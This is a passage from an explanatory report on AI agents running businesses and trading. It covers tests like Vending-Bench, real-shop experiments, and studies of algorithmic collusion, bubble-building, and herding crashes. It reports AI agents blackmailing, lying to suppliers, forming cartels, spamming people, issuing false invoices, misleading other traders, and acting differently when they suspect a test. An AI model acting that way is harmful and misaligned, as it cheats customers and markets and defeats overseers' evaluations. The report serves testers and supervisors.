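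- An older model, Claude Opus 4, blackmailed people more often when it said that a scenario was real than when it said that it was a test, according to The Rusty Claw's *Am I in a (cheap) simulation?*.

These results are compatible if suspecting that customers are imaginary affects a model differently from suspecting that someone is grading its conduct. The first suspicion gives an agent less reason to treat customers fairly, and the second gives it more. Vending-Bench provides strong grounds for the first and weaker grounds for the second, since its prompt mentions only money. It may therefore exaggerate misconduct, while a test advertised as a safety check could understate it.

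Nobody can correct test results for evaluation awareness by a fixed amount, because the size of its effect is unknown. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company did not estimate whether those choices became better or worse.

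Agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a simulation. The Rusty Claw cites a case in which Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated. If models learn in training that customers and suppliers are usually fake, some may assume the same when they run a real shop.

The instructions are another reason to be careful with these results. Claude World notes that the Opus 4.6 test told the agent to do "whatever it takes". Real businesses also face tax offices, card companies and angry reviews. But an owner can write a prompt just as crude as the one in Vending-Bench, and a small online shop may run for a long time before anyone inspects it. The test imitates a careless owner in a badly policed market fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what the same model would do in a company with clear, enforced rules.

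### What happens with real money

Agents running real businesses have made much less profit than those in simulations, and some have failed in different ways. In Anthropic's experiment with a shop in its San Francisco office, the first Claude agent lost money, partly because it was too nice. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic later added an AI "CEO" that set the agent targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. The Decoder reports that the shop eventually became profitable after better software and stricter procedures were introduced. It concludes that without strict guidelines such agents are often too friendly and lack business sense. The first agent ran on a 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its niceness does not contradict the ruthlessness of later models in Vending-Bench.

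In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing and sent 2,797 unwanted emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of people looking for work and sent them bulk messages. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it switched to sending invoices through a payment company, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The experimenters cancelled all the invoices. Most of the agents chose to be inactive for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break.

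This is the strongest evidence that misconduct also occurs outside simulations. It also shows that agents can cause harm without making a profit. No business succeeded, but strangers still had to deal with the spam and false bills. The agents cost about $2,800 in model fees and $360 in purchases. An official who watches only agents with significant sales would miss this kind of harm.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, gave newer models more money and firmer rules. Each agent had to invent its own business and sell to real customers online. In the first round, which began on November 30, 2026, three models started five businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists what each business received, including $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and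 delivery within 24 hours. Businesses also had to sell something that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

After 77 hours, the 15 shops had made 12 sales between them, and every one was losing money:

| Model | Sales in five shops | Average loss per shop | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

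The winner sold nothing but lost the least money, mostly because it spent only about $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Fable 5.2 made nearly all of the sales and came second. Three days is too short for almost any new shop to become profitable, so the ranking reflects spending more than skill.

MMM-Bench suggests that the simulated profits overstate what agents can earn from a new business. The vending-machine simulation supplied the customers an agent needed to turn $500 into $15,000. In MMM-Bench, agents had to find customers for a new online shop, and they mostly failed. A seller without customers cannot keep market prices high, whatever tactics it is willing to use. The more immediate risk to prices comes from agents that take over pricing or purchasing at established firms, which already have customers.

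### What a sound test would add

To find out whether misconduct raises profit, a tester should compare runs of the same model with and without it. In half of the runs, a filter could check every price the agent quotes to a supplier against the agent's records and return any false message for correction. Because the model's skill is the same in both halves, the difference in final balance would measure how much the agent earns by lying. The same method works for misconduct involving refunds and price agreements.

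Testers should also vary the penalty for lying. If a lie saves $350 and the supplier discovers one lie in ten, lying loses money on average once the penalty exceeds $3,500, so testers can set penalties below, near and above that level. An agent that becomes honest only when lying loses money will need supervision in any market where enforcement is weak, while one that stays honest with no penalty is a safer choice for an owner. The reporting channel should also lead to real consequences in some runs, because if an agent has learned that reports have no consequences, its behaviour shows little about how it would act under supervision.

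Tests should also vary the instructions. For *CoffeeBench*, researchers wrote a second prompt that set a revenue target of $20,000, higher than any model had reached without one, and warned that failure meant replacement. Comparing such a prompt with an ordinary profit instruction, and with one that requires lawful conduct, would separate the model's own tendencies from the effects of the owner's pressure. The owner should also test the whole system it plans to use, because the behaviour of a single agent may not predict that of a team. An Anthropic study of 12 simulated consulting and software tasks found that organisations made up of several agents improved their business scores but fell behind on ethics, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026).

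For a competition official, the biggest gap is that Andon Labs counts the games in which agents formed cartels but doesn't report how much customers were overcharged. A cartel that collapses within a day costs buyers little. Testers could measure the overcharge by recording what customers paid and comparing it with the competitive price for the same costs and demand.

No simulation can fully remove the agent's suspicion that it is in one, but testers can run identical situations with and without a line saying that the agent is being tested. A large difference in behaviour is a sign that the results will not carry over to real businesses. Examining real businesses is a better check, because their emails, invoices and refund records show whether a supplier quote was genuine and whether a customer got the money back. Reviewers can apply Andon Labs' definition of a lie to these records. If they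 choose a sample of ordinary days afterwards, nothing special about those days would signal a test to the agent.

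## Judging whether trading agents could move prices for their own profit

Most of the agent-run shops in the last section failed for lack of customers. An agent that trades shares or cryptocurrencies doesn't need to find customers, because an exchange matches its orders with other traders. It can also move prices directly, since large purchases push a price up and large sales push it down. The question is whether an agent can profit by distorting prices.

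### How an informed trader profits by revealing little

A financial price pools what many people know about an asset. It lets investors who have done no research buy at a roughly fair price, and it helps companies with improved prospects raise money more cheaply. When a price leaves out important information, savings go to the wrong companies.

People collect information only if they can profit from it, but trading on it reveals it to others. Suppose two traders learn that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

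| Shares each trader buys | Price | Profit each | Part of the news in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | Two thirds |
| 300 and 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | Half |
| 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 | Five eighths |

If one trader buys 400 shares, the other can't do better than buying 400 too, so the first row is the competitive outcome. A cartel would choose the second row. Informed traders who collude therefore trade less than they would if they competed, which leaves the rest of the market with a less accurate price. The third row shows the incentive each trader has to cheat on the cartel.

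### A market of informed trading programs

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market like this to see whether trading programs would learn to hold back. They built on a standard model of informed trading by Albert Kyle. Each round has a new asset and four kinds of participant:

- **Informed speculators.** There are at least two, and they know exactly what the asset is worth. Each earns (value − price) × order.
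- **Noise traders.** They buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
- **Information-insensitive investors.** They ignore news about the asset and buy more the further its price falls below the long-run average value.
- **A market maker.** It sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent them. It tries to keep both its own holdings and its pricing errors small.

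Each speculator is a Q-learning program, like the pricing agents of 2020. It remembers only the previous round's value and price, and it can't communicate with the others.

The programs often earned profits above the competitive level. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a summary for a central bank conference, shows that this happened when there was little noise trading and when there was a lot, but not in between. The collusive profits had different causes in the two cases.

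### Punishment when noise is low

When there is little noise, traders can detect cheating from the price. In the example above, a trader that buys 450 shares instead of 300 raises the price from $106 to $107.50. If noise traders rarely move the price by more than 20 cents, the other trader can infer the cheating and punish it by buying 400 shares in each of the next few rounds. Cheating earns an extra $225 once, and each round of competition costs the cheat $200, so two rounds of punishment are enough to deter a patient trader.

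Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues proved that rational traders cannot sustain it when noise is high, or when the other investors respond so strongly to prices that the price stays close to the asset's expected value. The strategy works only if traders can detect cheating from prices and if informed orders have little effect on the price, because a large effect would leave no profit to protect. These two conditions cannot both hold when noise is high or pricing is efficient.

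In the low-noise simulations, the trained programs traded aggressively after a large price deviation, and all of them earned less for a time. The dispute over pricing agents showed that such a reaction alone is weak evidence of a threat. Punishment is more plausible here because collusive profits also rose when noise fell and when the programs gave more weight to future profit, as the theory predicts.

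### Over-cautious learning when noise is high

With a lot of noise, the programs placed smaller orders because bad luck had led them to underestimate the profit from larger ones. Suppose noise traders now move the price by $5 in either direction, and the rival buys 300 shares. An order for 450 shares earns $2,025 on average but loses $225 in a bad round. An order for 300 shares earns $1,800 on average and still makes $300 in a bad round.

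A program given both average profits will choose the 450-share order. If it instead has to estimate them from its own results, and gives the latest result a weight of 0.15, one bad round lowers its estimate for that order to about $1,688 (ignoring the value of later rounds). The program then switches to 300 shares and gets no more results for the larger order, so it can't correct the estimate. An unusually good round has no lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the larger order and later results bring the estimate back down. Bad results can also make the program abandon the smaller order, but profits from that order vary less, so its estimate is less likely to get stuck far below the true average.

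Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. When every program learns to avoid large orders, together they trade somewhat like a cartel, although none is deterring the others. The ECB describes a similar "hot stove effect" in simulated fund investors. Each default they experience makes them value staying invested less, so they withdraw too often.

A tester can tell the two causes apart by changing the market or the programs' settings:

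| | Punishment | Over-cautious learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the noise | Collusive profits rise | Collusive profits fall |
| Give future profit more weight | Collusive profits rise | Little change |
| Look for who pays | Mainly information-insensitive investors | Mainly noise traders |

When over-cautious learning causes collusion, a program that discounts old results faster earns more from it. The owner could therefore contribute to the distortion just by setting the program to adapt quickly.

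Either way, the market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price. Prices also contain less information about value and deviate further from it. Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as a qualitative proof of concept, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

All the speculators also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps both kinds of collusion but is not strictly necessary for either. When they let the programs choose how sophisticated to be, the programs often settled on simple versions, although any one of them could have gained if it alone had upgraded. A real hedge fund entering the market might well use a more sophisticated program.

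### Planning agents that build a bubble

Manipulators push a price away from an asset's true value, whereas informed traders who hold back only slow the price's movement towards it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second model, developed by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which trading programs learn to manipulate prices together. Each program has a planning component that forecasts how its current trades will change the market it faces later.

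The second model includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. It also includes arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but have limited funds. In Goldstein's account, a typical bubble develops as follows:

1. The asset's true value rises, and the planning agents buy, as any informed trader would.
2. They buy so aggressively that the price overshoots the new value.
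3. The rising price attracts the positive-feedback investors, whose purchases push it up further.
4. The agents sell their holdings, and the price falls back to the true value.

The agents can also exaggerate a fall and buy at the bottom. Because the bubble starts with real news, the first purchases look like ordinary informed trading.

### A round trip in numbers

These illustrative figures do not come from the simulations. A share is worth $100 and trades at $100, and for simplicity there is no news. Every 1,000 shares bought or sold move the price by $1, and a large order trades at the average of the prices it moves through.

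Two agents buy 1,000 shares each. The price rises from $100 to $102, and they pay $101 on average. Trend followers respond by buying 3,000 shares, which takes the price to $105. The agents then sell all their shares at an average of $104 as the price falls to $103. They make $3 a share, or $6,000 in total. When the trend followers sell, the price returns to $100 and they lose $6,000.

Arbitrageurs who know the true value can spoil the plan by selling while the trend followers are buying:

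| Trend followers buy | Arbitrageurs sell | Price when the agents start selling | Agents' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $102 | $0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | $105 | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | $104 | $4,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $102 | $0 |
| 3,000 | 4,000 | $101 | −$2,000 |

The agents profit only if the trend followers buy more than the arbitrageurs sell. Otherwise, the agents sell at or below the average price they paid, and also pay any trading fees. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves a more general version for markets in which a formula sets the price. On average, a trader's own effect on the price cancels out over a round trip of buying and selling, so a trader can profit only by trading ahead of other people's predictable orders.

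Agents that work together each have a reason to sell early. In the example, the agent that sells first gets an average of $104.50 a share and the other gets $103.50. Punishment is also weak, because if one agent refuses to buy at the start, no large bubble forms and the others have little profit to take away from it later. Dou reports that the planning agents overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more complicated set of price triggers. They converged on building bubbles when feedback trading was strong.

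Manipulation does not require collusion, because one agent with enough money could make the whole round trip alone. But coordination makes manipulation harder to catch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) points out that when many agents take part, none may be large enough to identify as the manipulator.

### Agents as the trend followers

The trend followers could be other AI agents. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that during simulated bubbles, language-model traders switched from reasoning about what the asset was worth to chasing rising prices. Prompts written to correct this made the bubbles significantly smaller. Whether the same happens in markets that also include people is an open question.

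An agent can also create demand by spreading information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated trader that controlled a language model posting on a social feed. The trader learned to mislead another trader that traded on the mood of the posts, raising its own profit by about 50%. The same survey cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did, so agents may not always be so easy to mislead.

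### The Bank of England's warning about stress

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned in April 2025 that models might learn that stress events give them more opportunity to profit. It said the models could then exploit weaknesses in other trading firms in ways that trigger or amplify large moves in share or bond prices (News Sniffer, *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*).

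An agent might hold contracts that pay out after any large price move, up or down. It would then profit from a panic even if its own trades lost some money, so it would not need trend followers in the same way.

The Bank of England committee described a possibility and reported no observed case. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) notes that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. A year later, the Bank was still working with other countries' authorities to understand how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

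### Brunnermeier's argument

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, thinks people underestimate these dangers. In an October 2026 interview reported in TicinoNews' *«L'IA potrebbe manipolare (anche) i mercati finanziari»* (2026), he says AI agents could manipulate a market deliberately because, unlike older trading algorithms, they can learn and act strategically. The older algorithms follow fixed rules, and the sudden crashes they cause are mostly accidents.

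He imagines several agents buying a company's shares at once while social media posts create optimism, then selling to ordinary investors. He says agents could do this hundreds of times a day, and that bonds, currencies and interest rates are vulnerable too. He thinks an agent told by its owner to obey the law would still exploit every loophole that people had missed.

His August 2026 paper for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers gives a reason why other traders might not stop this. AI agents have learned a great deal about people from human writing, but people may be unable to work out why an agent trades as it does. Betting against a price rise is risky for traders who don't understand what caused it. If human traders become reluctant to take that risk, markets lose some of the arbitrageurs who made the round trip unprofitable in the table above.

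The mechanism in this part of the argument is convincing, but nobody has measured how many traders would withdraw. The idea of hundreds of schemes a day is less convincing. At 100 round trips a day, the trend followers in the example would lose $600,000 daily, so they would soon run out of money or change their behaviour unless new ones kept arriving. Brunnermeier describes his policy proposals as speculative and thinks that AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh its risks.

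### Three kinds of trader in crypto markets

In October 2026, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, compared agents with different objectives using hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies (AAVE, ETC and SUI). Each agent could hold nothing, half its maximum position or all of it. The researchers gave the agents different rewards:

- The arbitrageur earned rewards for profit and paid penalties for volatile returns and frequent trading.
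- The manipulator received a bonus for trading often and cared mostly about the short term.
- The herd-follower received a bonus for holding more after the price had risen and less after it had fallen.

Aldridge and colleagues then counted stress episodes, runs of hours in which a strategy lost more than 2%. Herd-followers had the most episodes and the shortest, while manipulators had the fewest and the longest. Arbitrageurs' returns were the most volatile, but also the most stable after adjusting for risk. They conclude that regulators should target specific behaviours, because a limit on volatility could penalise traders that do no harm.

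The experiment cannot show whether any agent would manipulate a market, because the agents traded separately against past prices that their orders could not affect. The "manipulator" is an agent inclined to trade often, which the researchers used as a stand-in for practices such as front-running (trading ahead of other people's orders). The results come from one training run per configuration, over about 73 days of trading. On two of the currencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing.

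Even the finding about herd-followers has a simple explanation. Aldridge later proved that a herd-follower that reacts to the last hour's price can have at most two stressed hours in a row, because it sells half its maximum position after each fall and soon holds nothing that can lose value. In the same model, however, adding herd-followers makes stress last longer in the market as a whole, which a supervisor who looked only at the traders' own losses would miss.

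The price data are more useful for judging whether a bubble scheme could have worked. If trend followers had consistently pushed prices further in the same direction, the variance of two-hour price changes would have been more than twice that of one-hour changes. It was only 1.0–1.7% above that level, and the difference was not statistically significant. So on average, an agent could not have relied on trend followers to extend a price move from one hour to the next. But a two-year average could hide brief episodes, and hourly data would not show trends lasting minutes.

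### How far the simulations carry over to real markets

Real investors can leave or change their strategy when they lose money, but some of the simulated ones can't. In the first model, the market maker adjusts its prices to the orders it receives, while noise traders and information-insensitive investors follow the same rules however much they lose. People may also know things that the programs don't. According to early theoretical work cited in Goldstein's slides for the ECB, human traders may still have an advantage over algorithms in many cases.

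The simulated markets are also thin, with a few large speculators and one asset at a time. Manipulating a deeper market takes more money. In the round-trip example, the agents needed $202,000 to raise the price by $2, and in a market a hundred times deeper they would need $20.2 million. A large fund could afford that, though most small owners could not. Many small company shares and cryptocurrencies also trade in markets with little depth.

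The type of agent may matter as much as the market. Brunnermeier cites research by Anand and colleagues (2025) in which Q-learning programs coordinated more than language-model agents, which behaved less predictably. Both Dou–Goldstein–Ji models use forms of Q-learning, so their results may not apply to a language model that reads the news and places orders.

Goldstein argues that results from AI agents should carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people, because the agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This is reasonable for agents that use a table of Q-values, but not for language-model agents, which often recognise simulations, as the vending-machine tests showed. Even a simple program can behave differently in a new market. In Dou and colleagues' results, a change in noise was enough to remove the collusive profits.

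Firms can also restrict what a trading agent does, for example by capping its positions or requiring a person to approve large orders. Brunnermeier said in October that investment funds still use AI mainly to analyse information, while people generally make the trading decisions. These limits reduce the present danger, but firms can loosen them whenever they expect to earn more that way.

Evidence from real trading could settle much of this, but Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

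### Records that would show manipulation

Trading records alone are rarely enough. A trader who honestly believed that the $100 share was worth $105 could also have bought it up to $102 and started selling at $105. A supervisor would need to know what the agent expected when it placed each order. The most useful records are:

- **The agent's estimate of the asset's value.** Buying well above that estimate is suspicious, although the agent may simply be following a trend that others started.
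- **Its forecasts of other traders' reactions.** A planning agent may calculate that its own purchases will attract buyers to whom it can sell. This is the closest thing to a written plan, though whether it amounts to intent in law is a separate question.
- **All orders and positions, with the owner and model version.** A supervisor can then add up the positions of agents that look small individually.
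- **Public posts and messages.** These show whether an agent, or another agent with the same owner, promoted the asset before selling it.
- **A working copy of the agent as it was on the day.** A supervisor can replay the same news in a simulated market without trend followers. An agent trading on the news should still buy, while one building a bubble should buy much less.

Supervisors must also decide which markets to examine first. They can do this with a simple count of how often price rises follow rises and falls follow falls. If prices tend to keep moving in the same direction, traders are probably reinforcing the moves, which is the condition that makes a bubble scheme profitable. Aldridge proves that volatility and trading volume cannot distinguish such a market from one in which traders counteract price moves.

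The count needs more data when the reinforcement is weak. By Aldridge's formula, about 110 observations are enough for a 5% error rate if the reinforcement is half as large as the typical effect of news. If it is a tenth as large, the count needs about 2,700, or nearly four months of hourly prices. The count can show where manipulation would be profitable, but a supervisor needs the agents' records to find out whether anyone is doing it.

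Coordination between firms is the hardest to detect because no single firm holds all the evidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that almost all studies recording messages or coordination between trading agents cover only one firm's system or a simulated market. To reconstruct how agents at three firms created a bubble, a supervisor would have to collect records from all three, with timestamps accurate enough to show which agent bought first.

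## Judging whether many similar agents make a market unstable

Agents can crash a market without any of them trying to move the price. Each may follow a rule that protects its own client, such as selling shares when losses mount, but the price can crash when many of them follow it at once. A supervisor who inspects the agents one at a time may find nothing wrong.

### How sensible selling becomes a crash

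Suppose bad news lowers a share from $100 to $98. Many agents have similar risk limits, so together they sell 500 shares for every $1 the price drops. Every 1,000 shares sold push the price down by $1.

1. After the $2 fall, the agents sell 1,000 shares, and the price drops to $97.
2. After that $1 fall, they sell another 500, and the price drops to $96.50.
3. Each later round is half the size of the one before, and the price settles at $96.

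The news justified a $2 fall, and the selling doubled it. No single agent could have prevented this by keeping its shares, and those that sold first got the best prices. If the agents had had different limits, or if some of them had waited a day, other investors would have had time to notice that the share was cheap.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC, the two US market regulators, reconstructed the sequence in a joint report that September:

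1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to supply 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them on. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The futures price fell about 3% in four minutes.
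3. By 2:45, the orders from willing buyers had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them to one another, and bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%.
4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.
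5. Buyers had meanwhile disappeared from many individual shares, partly because trading firms' own systems had paused. Some shares changed hands for one cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. These programs followed fixed rules and did not learn. The fund's program reacted to volume, not price, so a supervisor who looks only for rules that sell on falling prices could miss a dangerous one. Deliberate manipulation may also have contributed, as a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same futures market.

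US regulators and exchanges responded with several rules:

- They introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved too far too quickly, and from 2013 replaced these with price bands that follow each share's recent price.
- They lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to 7%. The 2010 crash had not reached the old one.
- They banned the placeholder quotes that had allowed trades at one cent.
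- In 2012, the SEC ordered a combined record of orders across US exchanges, since reconstructing the crash had taken nearly five months.

### Millions of clients and two independent opinions

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a market in which AI agents manage many people's savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US shares, chooses a portfolio, runs a risk check and trades. Half of the agents cut their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% of the agents halve their holdings when a client's losses pass 15%.

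Agents built on the same model tend to agree, and so, to a lesser degree, do agents built on competing models. Kohli's formula for the average correlation between two agents' views is

correlation = (1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H]

Here h is the part of a view that depends on the client's own circumstances (0.4), and ρ is the part of the models' opinions that all vendors share (0.48). H is market concentration, the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. It was 0.66 for chatbots in September 2026, when one vendor had 80.5% of users.

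The correlation is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49. With very many clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is one divided by the correlation, or about two. Splitting the market among countless equal vendors would bring H to zero, but shared opinions would still keep the correlation at 0.29, equivalent to about 3.5 decision-makers.

Chatbot use is a rough guide to which AI models will manage people's savings. Using the market shares of vendors that sell models to companies instead gives 2.7 decision-makers, so the conclusion does not depend much on which measure is used.

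### The multiplier from simultaneous selling

Kohli also derives how far an initial fall grows:

final fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

The loop gain κ is the further fall that the agents' selling adds for each 1% drop in price. It was 0.5 in the example of the $98 share. Kohli checked the formula by simulation at four values, and the last column applies them to a 2% fall:

| κ | Multiplier | A 2% fall becomes |
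|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40% |

κ grows in proportion to the agents' share of the market, so at some critical share it reaches 1 and selling causes more selling without limit. If agents with 10% of the market produced a κ of 0.5, the critical share would be 20%.

This assumes that twice as much selling moves the price twice as far. In Kohli's main simulations, moving the price twice as far takes four times as much selling, as studies of real trading suggest, so a cascade weakens as it grows. He found no critical share with agents holding up to 15% of the market. Even when he assumed that price moves are proportional to selling and gave every agent a risk rule, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, a multiplier of 1.06, with agents holding 20%.

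Most of the damage in these simulations therefore comes from the first wave, when many agents respond to the same turbulence at once, and little comes from later rounds. But the estimate is an average over ordinary and turbulent days, and κ could be much higher in a panic.

### Staggered selling works better than mixed models

Kohli measured extreme falls by the five-day drop in the index, caused by the agents, that only 1% of periods exceed. It was 0.62% with agents at 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. He then tried several remedies with agents at 5%:

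| Remedy | Change in extreme falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal vendors instead of one dominant vendor | About 0% |
| Views that depend more on each client | +6% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping agents' trading once it reaches 20% of daily volume | −35% |
| Giving agents different risk limits | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Diversifying agents' views does not prevent market-wide falls, because views mostly move money between shares. An agent that dislikes one company sells that company's shares and buys another's. The whole market falls only when agents reduce their total holdings, which the risk checks make them do. The three limits on automation together had no measurable cost to clients.

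But Kohli's model partly builds in this result. Agents from every vendor use the same risk formulas, so switching vendors cannot change when they sell. A real language-model agent might decide for itself when to leave the market, and then the mix of models could matter a great deal. The result is most convincing for agents whose risk limits are ordinary code. The model also leaves out investors who would deliberately trade against the agents, who could either steady prices or make the falls worse.

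Mixing vendors does reduce the damage when one model goes wrong. Kohli fed false bad news to one vendor's agents, and the index fell by up to 1.05% when that vendor had 80% of the market, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal vendors.

### Why dependence may be hard to reverse

If agents make a market fragile, firms could in principle go back to human judgment. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) argues that this becomes harder over time because people lose skills they no longer use.

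Suppose a fund's analysts typically misjudge a share's value by $10 and its AI by $9, so the fund switches to the AI. If the variance of the analysts' errors then grows by 5% a year, their typical error after ten years is about $12.80. The AI's typical error could rise to $11, worse than the analysts' original $10, and the fund would still have no reason to switch back. Managers also have a career reason to keep the AI, since one who abandons the tool everyone else uses and then does badly risks dismissal.

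The argument is sound if skills do decline, but Meng and Chen take the decline from research on memory and on airline pilots, not from measurements of fund managers. They estimate that AI makes losses in extreme events 18–54% larger. That range depends on an adoption rate of 70%, which they infer from how similar funds' portfolios have become, so they assume part of what they are trying to show.

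In their data, US funds' portfolios became only slightly more similar. On a scale where 0 means no shared holdings and 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. The growth of a few very large technology companies could also have caused this increase.

### Language-model traders and familiar bubbles

Similar agents can also push prices up together. *Dissecting AI Trading* describes an experiment in which 20 copies of the same language model traded one share for 20 rounds. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and the share paid either 0.40 or 1.00 with equal odds, an average of 0.70. The share was therefore worth 0.70/0.05 = 14, and a guaranteed buyout at the end kept that value constant.

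The average price across 14 models rose well above 14 and then fell back, as prices do in classic experiments with people. The agents chased rising prices and acted on their forecasts more readily than human investors usually do.

The average combines very different results from different models. The typical gap between the price and 14 was about 10 for GPT-4o mini and almost 11 for Llama 3.1, but only 0.2 for the newer Llama 3.3 and 0.03 for DeepSeek V3. Twenty copies of one model therefore produced an almost perfect market or a severe bubble, depending on the model. Mixing models sometimes helped, but in some pairings the model prone to bubbles drew the other into one.

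These models are all old now, and you can rarely calculate a real share's value with a simple formula. Still, the results are a good reason to test how a popular model trades before worrying about how many firms use it.

### Calmer days and worse crises

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect AI to reduce everyday volatility but make extreme events worse. They reason that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day. After a modest fall in price, an AI agent buys the cheaper asset, which steadies the price. If it concludes that a crisis is coming, it does best by selling before everyone else. Crises that once took days or weeks could then unfold in minutes or hours.

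The κ in the multiplier is negative on ordinary days and positive in a crisis. When κ is −0.5, the agents' buying reduces a 2% fall to 1.3%, but when κ is 0.8, the same agents increase a 2% fall to 10%.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue this from theory and do not test it. Kohli's simulations offer only partial support:

- **Ordinary days.** Yearly volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with agents holding 15% of the market, so the agents did not calm it.
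- **Extreme days.** Kurtosis, a statistic that rises when extreme days become more common relative to ordinary ones, fell from 8.5 to 7.6.
- **Past crises.** With agents holding 10% of the market, a replay of the 2020 crash was 8.6 percentage points deeper. A replay of 2008 was 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom.

Meng and Chen's model produces calm markets with worse extremes only once adoption passes a certain level. The type of agent also matters. The simulated fund investors described earlier, which withdrew too often, used Q-learning. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model investors in the same setting held varied beliefs and coordinated less.

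The evidence favours the narrower claim that agents with similar selling rules deepen fast crashes. Waiting for real crises to test the broader claim is impractical because a typical rich country has a systemic crisis only about once in 43 years. Supervisors could instead compare how agents trade on days when the market falls 1% with how they trade when it falls 5%. If agents buy on the 1% days and sell on the 5% days, that would support Danielsson and Uthemann.

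### The Bank of England's position in 2026

In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 1 April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reported evidence that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden, 2026). She added that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and that the Bank was working on simulations of when trading agents might herd.

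Breeden went further on 30 June in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) describes her concern as agents all responding in the same way to the same signal. Breeden said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) reports for Reuters that the Bank of England had for years considered its existing rules sufficient.

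The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that trading firms were using agents mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and describes the dangers beyond cyber-attacks as less immediate and in some cases more speculative. It warns that if agents start to outperform older models in tests, firms may rely on them more directly. It also records a significant rise in hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares, which would worsen any wave of selling because lenders can force borrowers to sell.

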